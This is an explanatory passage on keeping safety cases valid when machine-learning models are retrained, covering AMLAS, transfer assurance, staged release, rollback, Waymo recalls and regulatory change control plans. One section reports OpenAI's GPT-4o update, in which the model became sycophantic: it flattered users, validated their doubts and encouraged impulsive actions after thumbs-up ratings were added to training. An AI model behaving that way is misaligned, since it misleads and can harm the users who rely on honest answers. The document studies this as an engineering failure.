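The saving depends almost entirely on how confident the engineers are that the update did no harm. If they are only 55% sure, θ falls to 0.5 and the requirement rises to 3.3 million hours, so the old record saves nothing. Ordinary tests can't provide the missing confidence, because a test large enough to detect a change in such a low rate would make the old record unnecessary. A proof or a replay of stored cases might provide it for a small change, but for a retrained network the confidence would often rest on judgment.

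Even if engineers are certain that an update is no worse than the old version, they cannot assess it as if it were the old version. Suppose the old version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 cases. If the same probabilities held for the new version, 300 cases without a failure would reduce its expected failure rate to about 1 in 2,100. But the update may have reduced the failure rate of an imperfect version from 1 in 100 to 1 in 300. The new version would then certainly be no worse, but 300 successes would be much weaker evidence that it is perfect, and its expected failure rate would be about 1 in 1,100. Engineers who reused the old probabilities would therefore underestimate the risk by almost half.

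## Keeping a safety case valid after retraining

A passed test supports only one claim in a safety case, that version 2 detects enough collapsed lungs. The case also needs a hazard analysis, requirements, suitable training data and a working installation at the hospital. Retraining invalidates only some of this evidence, so a developer who can tell which parts still hold has less work to repeat.

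### How AMLAS builds a safety case

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building a safety case while developing the model. The method comes from the University of York and grew out of the 2019 survey by Ashmore and colleagues, two of whose authors helped to write it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate its six stages with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs:

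1. Scoping: engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out what the model must do. It has to detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1%, because needless braking can cause a collision too.
2. Requirements: they translate this into something that developers can measure, here a score of at least 0.90 for finding and locating signs, which must also hold in rain, fog and glare.
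3. Data: they show that the images are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. The images in the example came from Germany, so someone had to remove signs that do not occur on British roads.
4. Learning: the developers train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and test the candidates.
5. Verification: the chosen model faces separate data, weighted towards difficult cases, that played no part in its development. Sometimes engineers can also prove a property.
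6. Deployment: they test the model on the car's own hardware and monitor whether their assumptions hold in use.

Each stage relies on the earlier ones. A verification score of 0.90 is reassuring only if 0.90 was the right requirement, which depends on whether the engineers found the relevant hazards. The engineers record these dependencies in a diagram that connects every claim with its evidence and assumptions. New parameters affect the results of learning and verification, new images affect the data stage, and a new hospital can affect every stage back to scoping.

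### Transfer assurance

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) observe in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that current practice would require repeating the whole of AMLAS after any retraining. They propose transfer assurance, reusing the parts of a safety case that remain valid after an update and re-examining the rest. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep much of a network fixed and retrain only some layers.

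The process begins with initial development, in which engineers build the model and its safety case with AMLAS, then search the case for assumptions that could become false and create monitors for them. For instance, if the case assumes that a speech recogniser will receive only adult speech, a monitor has to detect when a child speaks.

In another example, a model classifies a certain kind of object correctly 87% of the time, and the safety case assumes that the system encounters one such object every 10 hours, which gives one error about every 77 hours. If the system starts to encounter one every 2 hours, it will make an error about every 15 hours, even though the model is as accurate as before. The proposed monitor counts how often the model reports such an object, so it depends on the same model whose performance is in doubt. If the model began to miss most of these objects, the count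 would fall, as it would if the system encountered fewer of them, and the monitor could not distinguish the two cases.

An assumption has to be written down before anyone can build a monitor for it, and monitors work better with independent information. Picardi and colleagues suggest using a moisture sensor to detect when fog is too thick for a road-sign model, and satellite positioning to catch a false reading of a 30 mph sign on a motorway. For the X-ray model, image files normally name the scanner's manufacturer, so software can raise an alert at the first image from an unfamiliar one. The hospital's records show how long radiologists take to reach images that the model has not flagged. Sensors can't detect that radiologists have agreed on a new definition of a collapsed lung, so a person has to watch for that.

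An alert leads to change analysis, which the developer can also begin without an alert, as with the move to hospital B. People who understand the safety case work out what the change affects and write a report. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to do this, because it takes judgement to see why a monitor exists and which parts of the argument depend on it. The model, the safety case or both may need to change.

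In redevelopment, the developer retrains the model and repeats only the affected parts of AMLAS. Picardi and colleagues want developers to consider how much evidence will stay valid when they choose a retraining method, because a method that changes less may preserve more of it. If the model has to recognise a new subclass of objects, the developer must justify the new images and labels, but may be able to keep the evidence about the old data and the frozen parts of the network. The developer must then revise the monitors to fit the revised safety case, and the system returns to operation until the next alert.

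The proposal is still a concept. Picardi and colleagues acknowledged that developers had no guidance on whether to collect new data, relabel old data or restrict the model's use. They also had no strategy for assuring only part of an incrementally trained model, although the proposal depends on one. Nobody seems to have published a trial on a real system since. In 2025 Paterson and colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote the proposal, still described continuous assurance as future work.

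### Moving the X-ray model to hospital B

Suppose the developer wants to train version 2 on images from both hospitals and use it at both. The safety case for version 1 requires it to find 85% of collapsed lungs at hospital A. Here is how transfer assurance might divide the work (all figures for the X-ray model are invented):

| AMLAS stage | What can probably stay | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
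| Scoping | Hazard analysis for hospital A | Hazards in hospital B's way of working |
| Requirements | 85% detection rate at hospital A | Detection rate needed at hospital B |
| Data | Hospital A's images and labels | Hospital B's images and labels, and the balance of the combined data |
| Learning | Reasons for choosing this type of network, if it can handle both scanners | Training record and internal tests |
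| Verification | Test method | All results, at both hospitals |
| Deployment | Speed and file-transfer checks at hospital A, if the network keeps its size | Installation at hospital B, and monitors at both |

The hazard analysis for hospital A can't simply be reused at hospital B. A missed collapsed lung is dangerous at either hospital, but the requirement depends on what happens after the miss. Suppose a radiologist at hospital A reaches an unflagged image after 4 hours, and the hospital accepts an average delay of 0.6 hours per collapsed lung. The model may then miss 15%, because 0.15 · 4 = 0.6. If the wait at hospital B is 12 hours, the same tolerance allows the model to miss only 5%. A version 2 that found 90% there would meet the old requirement of 85% and still cause too much delay. Even 5% may be too many, because harm may rise faster than the length of the delay.

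Combining datasets can bias a network even when every label is correct. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images from hospital A show a collapsed lung, but only 100 of 10,000 from hospital B do. An image from hospital A is ten times as likely to show a collapse, so a network trained on both sets could learn to treat the look of that hospital's scanner as a sign of disease. It might then give patients at hospital B scores that are too low. Evidence about each set separately would not reveal the problem.

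To verify the new version, the developer could try to use version 1's record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a pattern for systems that keep changing, which includes the claim that a new version is as safe as the previous one. At hospital A, a non-inferiority test could support that claim. At hospital B, the comparison is little evidence that the new version is safe, because version 1 never had a valid safety case there.

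Transfer assurance would therefore spare the developer from relabelling hospital A's images and reopening its requirements, but the developer would still have to run the tests, which take longest when collapsed lungs are rare.

### Restricting use instead of retraining

Picardi and colleagues point out that operators can sometimes avoid using a system in the situation that raised the alert, and narrow the safety case to match. At hospital B this would mean not using version 1 at all, since every scanner there is unfamiliar. The restriction makes more sense when it affects only a small part of a hospital's work.

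Suppose hospital A sees five collapsed lungs a week and buys a portable scanner that takes 3% of its X-rays. If the cases are spread evenly, that scanner will record about eight collapsed lungs a year, and the developer will need almost 13 years to collect 100 for a test. A simple program can instead leave the portable scanner's images in the ordinary queue without a score. Version 1 stays unchanged, so the evidence about its performance on the other images remains valid.

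A restriction like this works if software can reliably recognise the excluded cases and the hospital has a safe way to handle them. But hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so the restriction would deny the model's help to people who may need it most. If collapsed lungs are more common than average among these patients, the developer could collect test cases sooner than the calculation suggests.

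### A safety case in a real hospital

The closest thing to a trial is a study of a model that had not been retrained. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines Paige Prostate Suite, which marks suspected cancer on images of tissue samples. The software already had regulatory approval, and three NHS hospital trusts in England were trying it out. The researchers, two of whom had worked for the manufacturer, mapped how one hospital used the software, looked for hazards at each step and compared these with the hazards identified during development.

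Some of their findings had little to do with the model. The hospital did not want the software to receive patients' identities, so another program removed them and later matched the results to the patients. This created a new way for a result to reach the wrong patient, and the hospital's IT staff responded by generating a unique link for each one. The other two trusts connected the software differently, which brought different risks, so Hospital B would need the same kind of analysis even if version 2 read every X-ray perfectly.

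Other protections do depend on the model. The software marks the most suspicious spot on an image. In an earlier study, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the marker pointed to healthy tissue. The later version also displays a map of all suspicious tissue, which Jia and colleagues count as protection against a misplaced marker. But the same model produces the marker and the map, so an update could make both worse at once.

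*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) gives the results of the wider study. Pathologists used the software in 1,049 of 1,613 cases. For 386 patients, they made an initial judgement before seeing its output. After seeing it, they changed the diagnosis or cancer grade for 21 of these patients (5.4%), and five of the changes might have affected treatment. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the findings as evidence of safe and effective use.

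These figures measure the software's effect on diagnoses, not how much the safety case contributed to it. Jia and colleagues had based their risk ratings on expert judgement, and the lowest-level claims in their published argument still needed evidence from the hospital and the wider evaluation. The manufacturer also fixes the parameters of each released version, so the work did not test whether the argument would remain valid after retraining. Paterson and colleagues list further uses of AMLAS, for sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire detection, but do not report retraining a model in any of them.

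### Safety cases that change during operation

In a dynamic safety case, operational data continually refresh the evidence and the engineers' confidence in each claim. Ewen Denney and colleagues first presented the idea in 2015. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, worked out one form of it for a model that detects traffic cones. They express confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. After r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones,

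belief = r / (r + s + 2),

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

In testing, the model found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and hardly any uncertainty. Herd and colleagues then added some uncertainty by hand, because the test data might have unknown flaws.

During operation, the claim is checked by a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that counts against the claim when crossed. Here, a video frame counts as a violation if the model misses at least half of the cones in it. After every ten frames, the method combines the new observations with the old ones, then moves some belief to disbelief as an extra penalty for violations.

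The penalty makes a large difference. Version 1's 90 detections out of 100 give a belief of 88.2%. Suppose a monitor at the hospital then records eight good days and two violations. Simply adding these counts lowers belief to 87.5%, a drop too small to notice. If the penalty also removes a share of the belief in proportion to the evidence of violations, here a sixth, belief falls to about 73%. The lower figure is useful as a warning, but it no longer estimates how often the model is right.

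The choice of threshold can also undermine the method. In the cone example, a frame in which the model misses two of five cones counts as favourable evidence, and so does a frame with no cones. Confidence in a claim that rests on a detection rate of 96% could therefore rise even if the detector always missed 40% of cones. Herd and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A hospital would have to wait for the correct answers or monitor a less direct measure.

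They suggest that a lasting fall in confidence could trigger retraining, but their formula has no step that discards old observations when the model changes. If version 2 kept version 1's counts, the safety case would show great certainty about a model that had barely run. The developer would have to reset the claims about the model's outputs or justify giving limited credit to the old record.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes software that links each claim to the part of the design that supports it and, after a change, sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then plan new proofs, simulations or reviews according to their cost and importance for safety. The links lead to formal models of a robot's design, but a retrained network has no comparable description, so every claim about its outputs would presumably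 be classed as uncertain.

### Standards for changed systems

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case. Herd and colleagues report that the standard defines an argument as valid only if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself is valid. Test results from the model before retraining do not meet this condition for a claim about the retrained model, so the developer has to replace them or justify keeping them. The standard's scope, which GlobalSpec reproduces, also includes the effects of inaccurate or biased field reports and training data. The current edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL Standards & Engagement announced the addition of trucking in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

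ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* lists measures after deployment among its topics, along with data, safety analysis and assurance arguments. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the standard's lifecycle to one object detector.

Aviation has an older precedent, the safety case written specifically for a change to an operational service. *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019), guidance from the CAA, the British aviation regulator, sets out how authorities should assess one. This precedent weakens the claim that model updating has no clear counterpart.

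Developers still lack a rule for deciding which evidence remains valid after retraining. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists such rules as work still to be done. It suggests that an update may need only local re-examination if the component keeps its interface contract, the agreed terms on which other parts use it. For the X-ray model, that contract would have to include error rates, because version 2 could accept the same images and return the same kind of probability while missing different patients.

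### Whether any old evidence can be kept

Picardi and colleagues concede that developers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the data will affect a model. This threatens their own proposal, because developers who cannot tell which outputs a change will affect also cannot tell which test results still hold, and should discard them all.

With ordinary software, engineers can often avoid this conclusion because they know which features a piece of evidence depends on. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) works through a change to a medical infusion pump and shows formally that existing configurations without a visual display keep all their assurance. Engineers can't make the same deduction for a neural network because it has no comparable list of features.

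The objection is right about the model's outputs, but some evidence does not depend on the model's parameters. A correct label stays correct after retraining, and changing the weights does not make radiologists take longer to reach an unflagged image. Other evidence seems independent of the model but is not. In the prostate cancer study, one protection was to train pathologists with examples of the software's typical errors. An update can change those errors, so the training can become outdated even if the hospital's procedures stay the same.

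Freezing layers can preserve somewhat more. Suppose the frozen part of the network turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer computes

score = w · φ(x).

If cropping the scanner's label out of an image leaves every feature unchanged, it cannot change the score under any weights w, so the old test result still holds after retraining. If cropping shifts one feature by 0.01, the score moves by 0.05 when that feature has a weight of 5, and by 0.5 when retraining raises the weight to 50. The developer can reuse the measured shift but has to recalculate its effect on the score. The detection rate does not carry over, because new weights can reorder the patients. Even in the earlier toy model with air and a chest drain, changing the two weights altered the scores of recovered patients.

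Certified limits on the parameters address the objection better, but only for the property the developer has stated and proved. They do not cover the new installation or the users' knowledge of the model's errors.

A developer can avoid deciding which test results to keep by repeating every test automatically. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) outlines such a process for driverless trains at Siemens. Automated tests check the new model alone, then within the train's software in a simulation, then on the real hardware. On the track, the model first runs in a shadow mode that collects data without controlling the train, and later takes control on test runs. An independent assessor examines the safety case before release. DNV, a company that assesses industrial safety, has proposed *AssuranceOps*, which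 would similarly keep the safety case current with every release, but neither source reports a trial.

Automation makes tests easier to run, but people still have to supply the requirements and the data. Zeller and colleagues leave open how to describe a train's operating conditions precisely enough for software to derive the test scenarios. At hospital B, an automated test would keep checking for an 85% detection rate even if patients there needed 95%, and it could not collect new cases of collapsed lung faster than patients arrive. Independent assessment also takes time, and because of it railway operators now wait months or years between software updates. If an assessor needed three months for each version of the X-ray model and the developer retrained it every month, at most one version in three could reach the hospitals.

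## Releasing an update, watching it and withdrawing it

After an assessor approves version 2, engineers still have to install it on equipment that hospitals are using. An installation error can make a good model fail, and a successful installation doesn't show that the model is good.

### Changing versions in a working system

The simplest precaution is to put the system into a safe state, in which a failure would not create an unreasonable risk. For a self-driving car, that could mean parking it with the brake on, the doors locked and nobody inside. The manufacturer might also allow updates only in the owner's driveway or at a service centre. Hospital A could switch off the X-ray model for ten minutes while radiologists read images in order of arrival.

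If a system must run continuously, it can have two channels, one live and one backup. Engineers update the backup, make it live and then update the other channel. The system has no backup during either update. Engineers may want to leave the old version on the other channel for a few days so that they can return to it quickly. But if the live channel breaks down during that time, the old version takes over and users may not notice. The system should therefore record which version produced each output.

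A third option is to replace code while it runs, which some languages, such as Erlang, support. This is easy for a model that reads single X-rays, because version 1 can finish the current image and version 2 can take the next. It is harder for a car's model that tracks a cyclist across video frames. It stores intermediate results that the new version may misinterpret, and if engineers discard them, the car briefly loses track of the cyclist.

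To load an update, engineers can follow the practice for field-loadable aircraft software. They have to detect corrupted or incomplete files, check that the software suits the equipment and prevent anyone from starting the loading by accident. A common way to detect corruption is to use a checksum, a number calculated from the whole file. The developer sends the checksum with the update, and the equipment calculates it again. If the two numbers differ, the file has changed on the way. Because an attacker who alters the file can also recalculate the checksum, the developer should add a digital signature, which requires a secret key to create.

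These checks matter even more for models, because a half-loaded network may keep producing numbers where a half-loaded program would often crash. In the toy model that scores a rim of air and a chest drain, suppose the old weights are 0 and 1 and the new ones are 1 and 0. If loading stops after only the second weight has changed, both are 0 and no patient triggers the alarm.

An intact model can also be incompatible with the software around it. For example, the hospital's program may supply brightness values from 0 to 255 when version 2 expects values from 0 to 1. The developer can guard against this by sending some reference images with the scores and alarms they should produce. After loading the model, the equipment processes these images and rejects the update if the results differ. The hospital then knows that it has installed the model the developer tested, and can use the rest of the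 aviation procedure almost unchanged.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version processes live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. Suppose hospital B takes 200 chest X-rays a day and sees five collapsed lungs a week (all figures for the X-ray model are invented). After four weeks of shadow running, version 2 will have processed 5,600 images, and engineers will know whether it crashes, runs too slowly or flags far more images than version 1. If the two versions disagree on 2% of the images, radiologists can reread all 112.

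However, four weeks yield only about 20 cases of collapsed lung, a fifth of what the developer needs to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 80%. Comparing the versions also doesn't reveal errors that both make. If doctors order a confirming scan only when version 1 raises an alarm, the hospital has to arrange separate checks for images that only version 2 flags.

Shadow running cannot show how people will respond to the new version. Radiologists may trust it too much, or start to ignore it if it raises more false alarms. Engineers can see that the new version of a self-driving car's software would have braked earlier, but not how the driver behind would have reacted.

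### Staged release

In a staged release, a few units get the new version first and the others follow in steps if nothing goes wrong. If the developer chooses the first units at random and compares them with the rest, the release is also an experiment, often called an A/B test. It can show how the update affects users and quickly detect large changes in common events, such as a doubling of alarms.

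Rare harms are much harder to detect. Suppose a fault causes one injury per 10,000 unit-days of operation. A fleet of 1,000 units would then have an injury every ten days on average. If the developer first releases the update to 20 units for two weeks, they run for 280 unit-days, and the chance of seeing even one injury is less than 3%. The developer would probably conclude that the release had gone well and extend it to the whole fleet.

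A slow release does not always prevent injuries either. If engineers would recognise the fault only after three injuries, three will occur whether the release is fast or slow. With 20 units, they would take about four years to accumulate. Staging helps more when injuries are reported late. If each report takes 20 days to reach the developer, the full fleet causes two more injuries on average in that time, while 20 units cause 0.04. A stage should therefore last longer than it usually takes to learn the correct answers.

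The first units may also differ from the rest. A developer may prefer to start with hospitals that have good IT support and familiar scanners, where the update is least likely to fail. Even choosing the first hospitals at random raises an ethical question, because their patients bear more of the risk.

### Rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The developer has to keep the old parameters with the matching alarm threshold and image-processing code to make this possible, and should practise the procedure before it is needed. Deciding in advance which measurements will trigger a rollback also helps, since people who have worked on an update for months may be slow to give up on it.

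Rollback cannot undo harm already done. It also leaves the faulty version's records in the operational data, where they could influence version 3 unless the developer marks or removes them. And the old version may no longer be safe. If hospital A bought new scanners after installing version 2, version 1 would return to a setting that its safety case never covered. It may then be safer to switch the model off and let radiologists read the images in order of arrival.

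### One version or many

If every unit in a fleet runs the same version, a fault in that version affects all of them. In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

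Running several versions in a fleet makes a serious fault more likely but usually limits it to fewer units. Suppose each new version has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If all 1,000 units in a fleet run one version, there is a 10% chance that all of them are affected. With five independent versions on 200 units each, the chance that at least one version is faulty rises to 41%, but the chance that all five are faulty is only 1 in 100,000. The expected number of affected units is 100 in both cases. In practice, the protection would be weaker because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

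The developer would also have to assure five models. Each would get only a fifth of the fleet's operating hours as evidence and would need its own tests, monitors and updates. If the five versions had to work with four types of scanner, the developer would have 20 combinations to test. The 2019 survey listed monitoring and controlling fleet-wide diversity as an open problem, and there is still no general rule for choosing the number of versions. A reasonable compromise is to run one main version and keep the previous one on part of the fleet for a while, for comparison and as a fallback. The drawback is that patients in that part of the fleet have to wait for any improvement.

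### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used several of these methods for an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and still had to withdraw the update within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained the training and review in more detail. During training, several reward signals rate the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and highly rated answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a form of operational data that can favour agreeable answers.

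An extra signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if both signals count equally, the flattering answer averages 0.75 and the honest one 0.65.

The update also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

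Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI followed the favourable measurements rather than the testers' impressions and released the update.

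The A/B test was not fully independent of training, because OpenAI's measurements in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to please users would therefore probably do well in the test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring and feedback from users had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. This reduced the harm without changing any parameters. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

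OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not actively announced this update because it expected the change to be small. A rule of notifying users only about large measured changes could also have left them uninformed, since none of the measurements covered sycophancy.

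Developers of safety-critical systems can learn from the incident that changes tested separately may do harm when combined, and that a release test can share a bias with the training data. But OpenAI's fast recovery is weak evidence that a hospital could recover as quickly, because OpenAI controlled the servers and the fault was common enough for many users to notice within days. If version 2 of the X-ray model missed two more collapsed lungs in every hundred, a single radiologist would probably not notice. We also cannot tell from the incident whether OpenAI's process would meet a safety-critical standard, because OpenAI's accounts describe no safety case with an agreed limit on sycophancy.

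### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The company had earlier programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software in some cars determined that they were in the bus's way, and they moved on.

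This is a good example of entanglement, since a change to prediction caused an older, unchanged feature to misfire. The report does not specify whether Waymo had retrained a model or rewritten code, so the change may not have been a model update.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided on an urgent fix. Waymo began rolling it out in stages on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

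A small first stage would probably have missed the fault. If all 3,067 cars were in use, the 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November amount to about one per 13,000 car-days. At that rate, a one-week trial with 150 cars would have had about an 8% chance of producing a citation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the record of the regulator's first investigation, estimates 2,000 vehicles, which would raise the chance to about 12%. Citations undercount the events, so a company that reviews its own recordings could have a better chance of finding the fault.

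Violations continued after the fix. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter in which the Austin school district counted five violations after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet, but this cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

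In that case, the car had stopped correctly and a person made the mistake, so a test of the software alone could have missed the problem. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. They are also investigating an incident on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, one on 25 March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was fully deployed. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after the rollout was about four times as long as the period between the faulty release and the end of the rollout, although it included the summer holidays. If, hypothetically, 70% of the incidents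 came later, the monthly number would still have fallen. The public cannot calculate the real change because the total is hidden, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

The school district had asked Waymo not to operate while children were getting on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it considered the fix sufficient and believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The restriction would have reduced the risk while Waymo gathered evidence that the fix worked. It would also have left passengers without the service at those hours, and some might have travelled with human drivers instead.

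### UN Regulation 156

Many countries outside the United States have binding rules for vehicle updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates and sets requirements for the vehicles. The original text, which Glama reproduces, defines software as "digital data and instruction" in an electronic control system. A model's learned parameters are digital data, so an update to them appears to fall under the regulation.

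Intecs Solutions (2021) summarises the main duties for vehicles:

- The manufacturer has to protect the delivery of updates and ensure that they are authentic and intact.
- The vehicle's software identification numbers must be readable and protected from tampering.
- An update over a wireless connection may start only if the vehicle has enough power and is able to carry it out safely.
- If the update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore its functions.
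- The manufacturer has to inform users about each update and its completion.

Zastrow (2021), in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, adds that nobody may drive the vehicle during an update if that would be unsafe. The manufacturer must also assess whether an update affects the vehicle's compliance with other regulations and document the result.

The current version includes the 01 series of amendments, which mainly revises the rules for software identification numbers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). These numbers link a vehicle's software to its approvals under particular regulations, such as those for steering or braking. Since 4 June 2026, the series has bound all countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2026). Officials are still clarifying the details, and one paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the new rules as requiring a number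 for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update to registered vehicles, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system.

Identification numbers help a manufacturer find every car with a faulty version, but they do not measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. The duty to restore a vehicle's functions applies when an update fails to install, so a retrained model that installs correctly but overlooks more cyclists would not trigger it. The manufacturer would have to discover the decline in its own tests, and the regulation does not prescribe how to test a retrained model or how many errors it may make.

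## Regulatory permission for updates planned in advance

UN Regulation 156 lets the manufacturer decide how to test a retrained model. Some medical regulators now review the tests before the manufacturer trains a new version, then let it release any version that passes.

The FDA usually evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer that changes the device generally has to make another submission. In April 2019, about a month before Ashmore and colleagues published their claim about updating, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as an alternative for software that learns from data. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without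 another submission.

The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to all three main routes to the American market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to an existing product, De Novo authorisation for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can choose whether to submit a plan.

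### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and release them. FDA's earlier edition of the guidance (2024) divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

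A plan for the X-ray model might look like this (all figures are invented):

- Description of modifications: once a year, the developer may retrain the same type of network on images from scanner manufacturers that version 1 never encountered. The output remains a single score, and hospitals still use it only to order the radiologists' queue.
- Modification protocol: two radiologists label the images without seeing the model's output. Each hospital supplies a test set with 250 collapsed lungs, which the developer keeps out of training. The new version must find at least 85% of them at every hospital and must not be worse than any approved version by more than 5 percentage points. It then runs in shadow mode for four weeks before release.
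- Impact assessment: the main benefit is better detection on unfamiliar scanners. The main risk is that the model forgets what it could do at hospital A, and the test there should reveal this.

The permission covers only what the plan describes. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also deals with changes that still trigger a new submission. For the X-ray model, the division would probably be as follows:

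| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The retrained model passes every planned test | The developer may release it without a new submission |
| It finds only 84% of collapsed lungs at one hospital | The plan does not permit its release |
| The developer wants to widen the margin from 5 points to 8 | The regulator must first authorise the revised plan |
| The model is also to detect broken ribs | New submission |
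| Hospitals want to discharge patients on the score alone | New submission, because the intended use has changed |
| The developer corrects a spelling mistake in the manual | The ordinary rules apply, and these rarely require a submission |

### The international principles

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators try to align their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (document N90) in 2026. The document describes much the same plan but uses slightly different names for the three parts. It sets no legal requirements, and some countries do not accept such plans.

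N90 contains five principles for these plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, describing specific changes within the device's original intended use. It should be risk-based, so that the manufacturer designs it around the harm a change could do, and evidence-based, with evidence gathered throughout the device's life. It should be transparent to users and regulators. The manufacturer should also take a total product lifecycle perspective, continuing to consider new data and users' experience. Most of this would be good advice for any medical device. The requirement of clear bounds is the principle that most distinguishes a plan from a general licence to make changes.

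Under N90, acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and the manufacturer needs a mechanism to stop any change that fails them. The impact assessment should compare the device with and without each change, consider how one change may affect another and, where possible, describe the combined effect of all the changes. The combined effect matters for entangled models. For example, retraining on data from new scanners and raising the alarm threshold might each be harmless, but together they could push the faintest collapses below the threshold.

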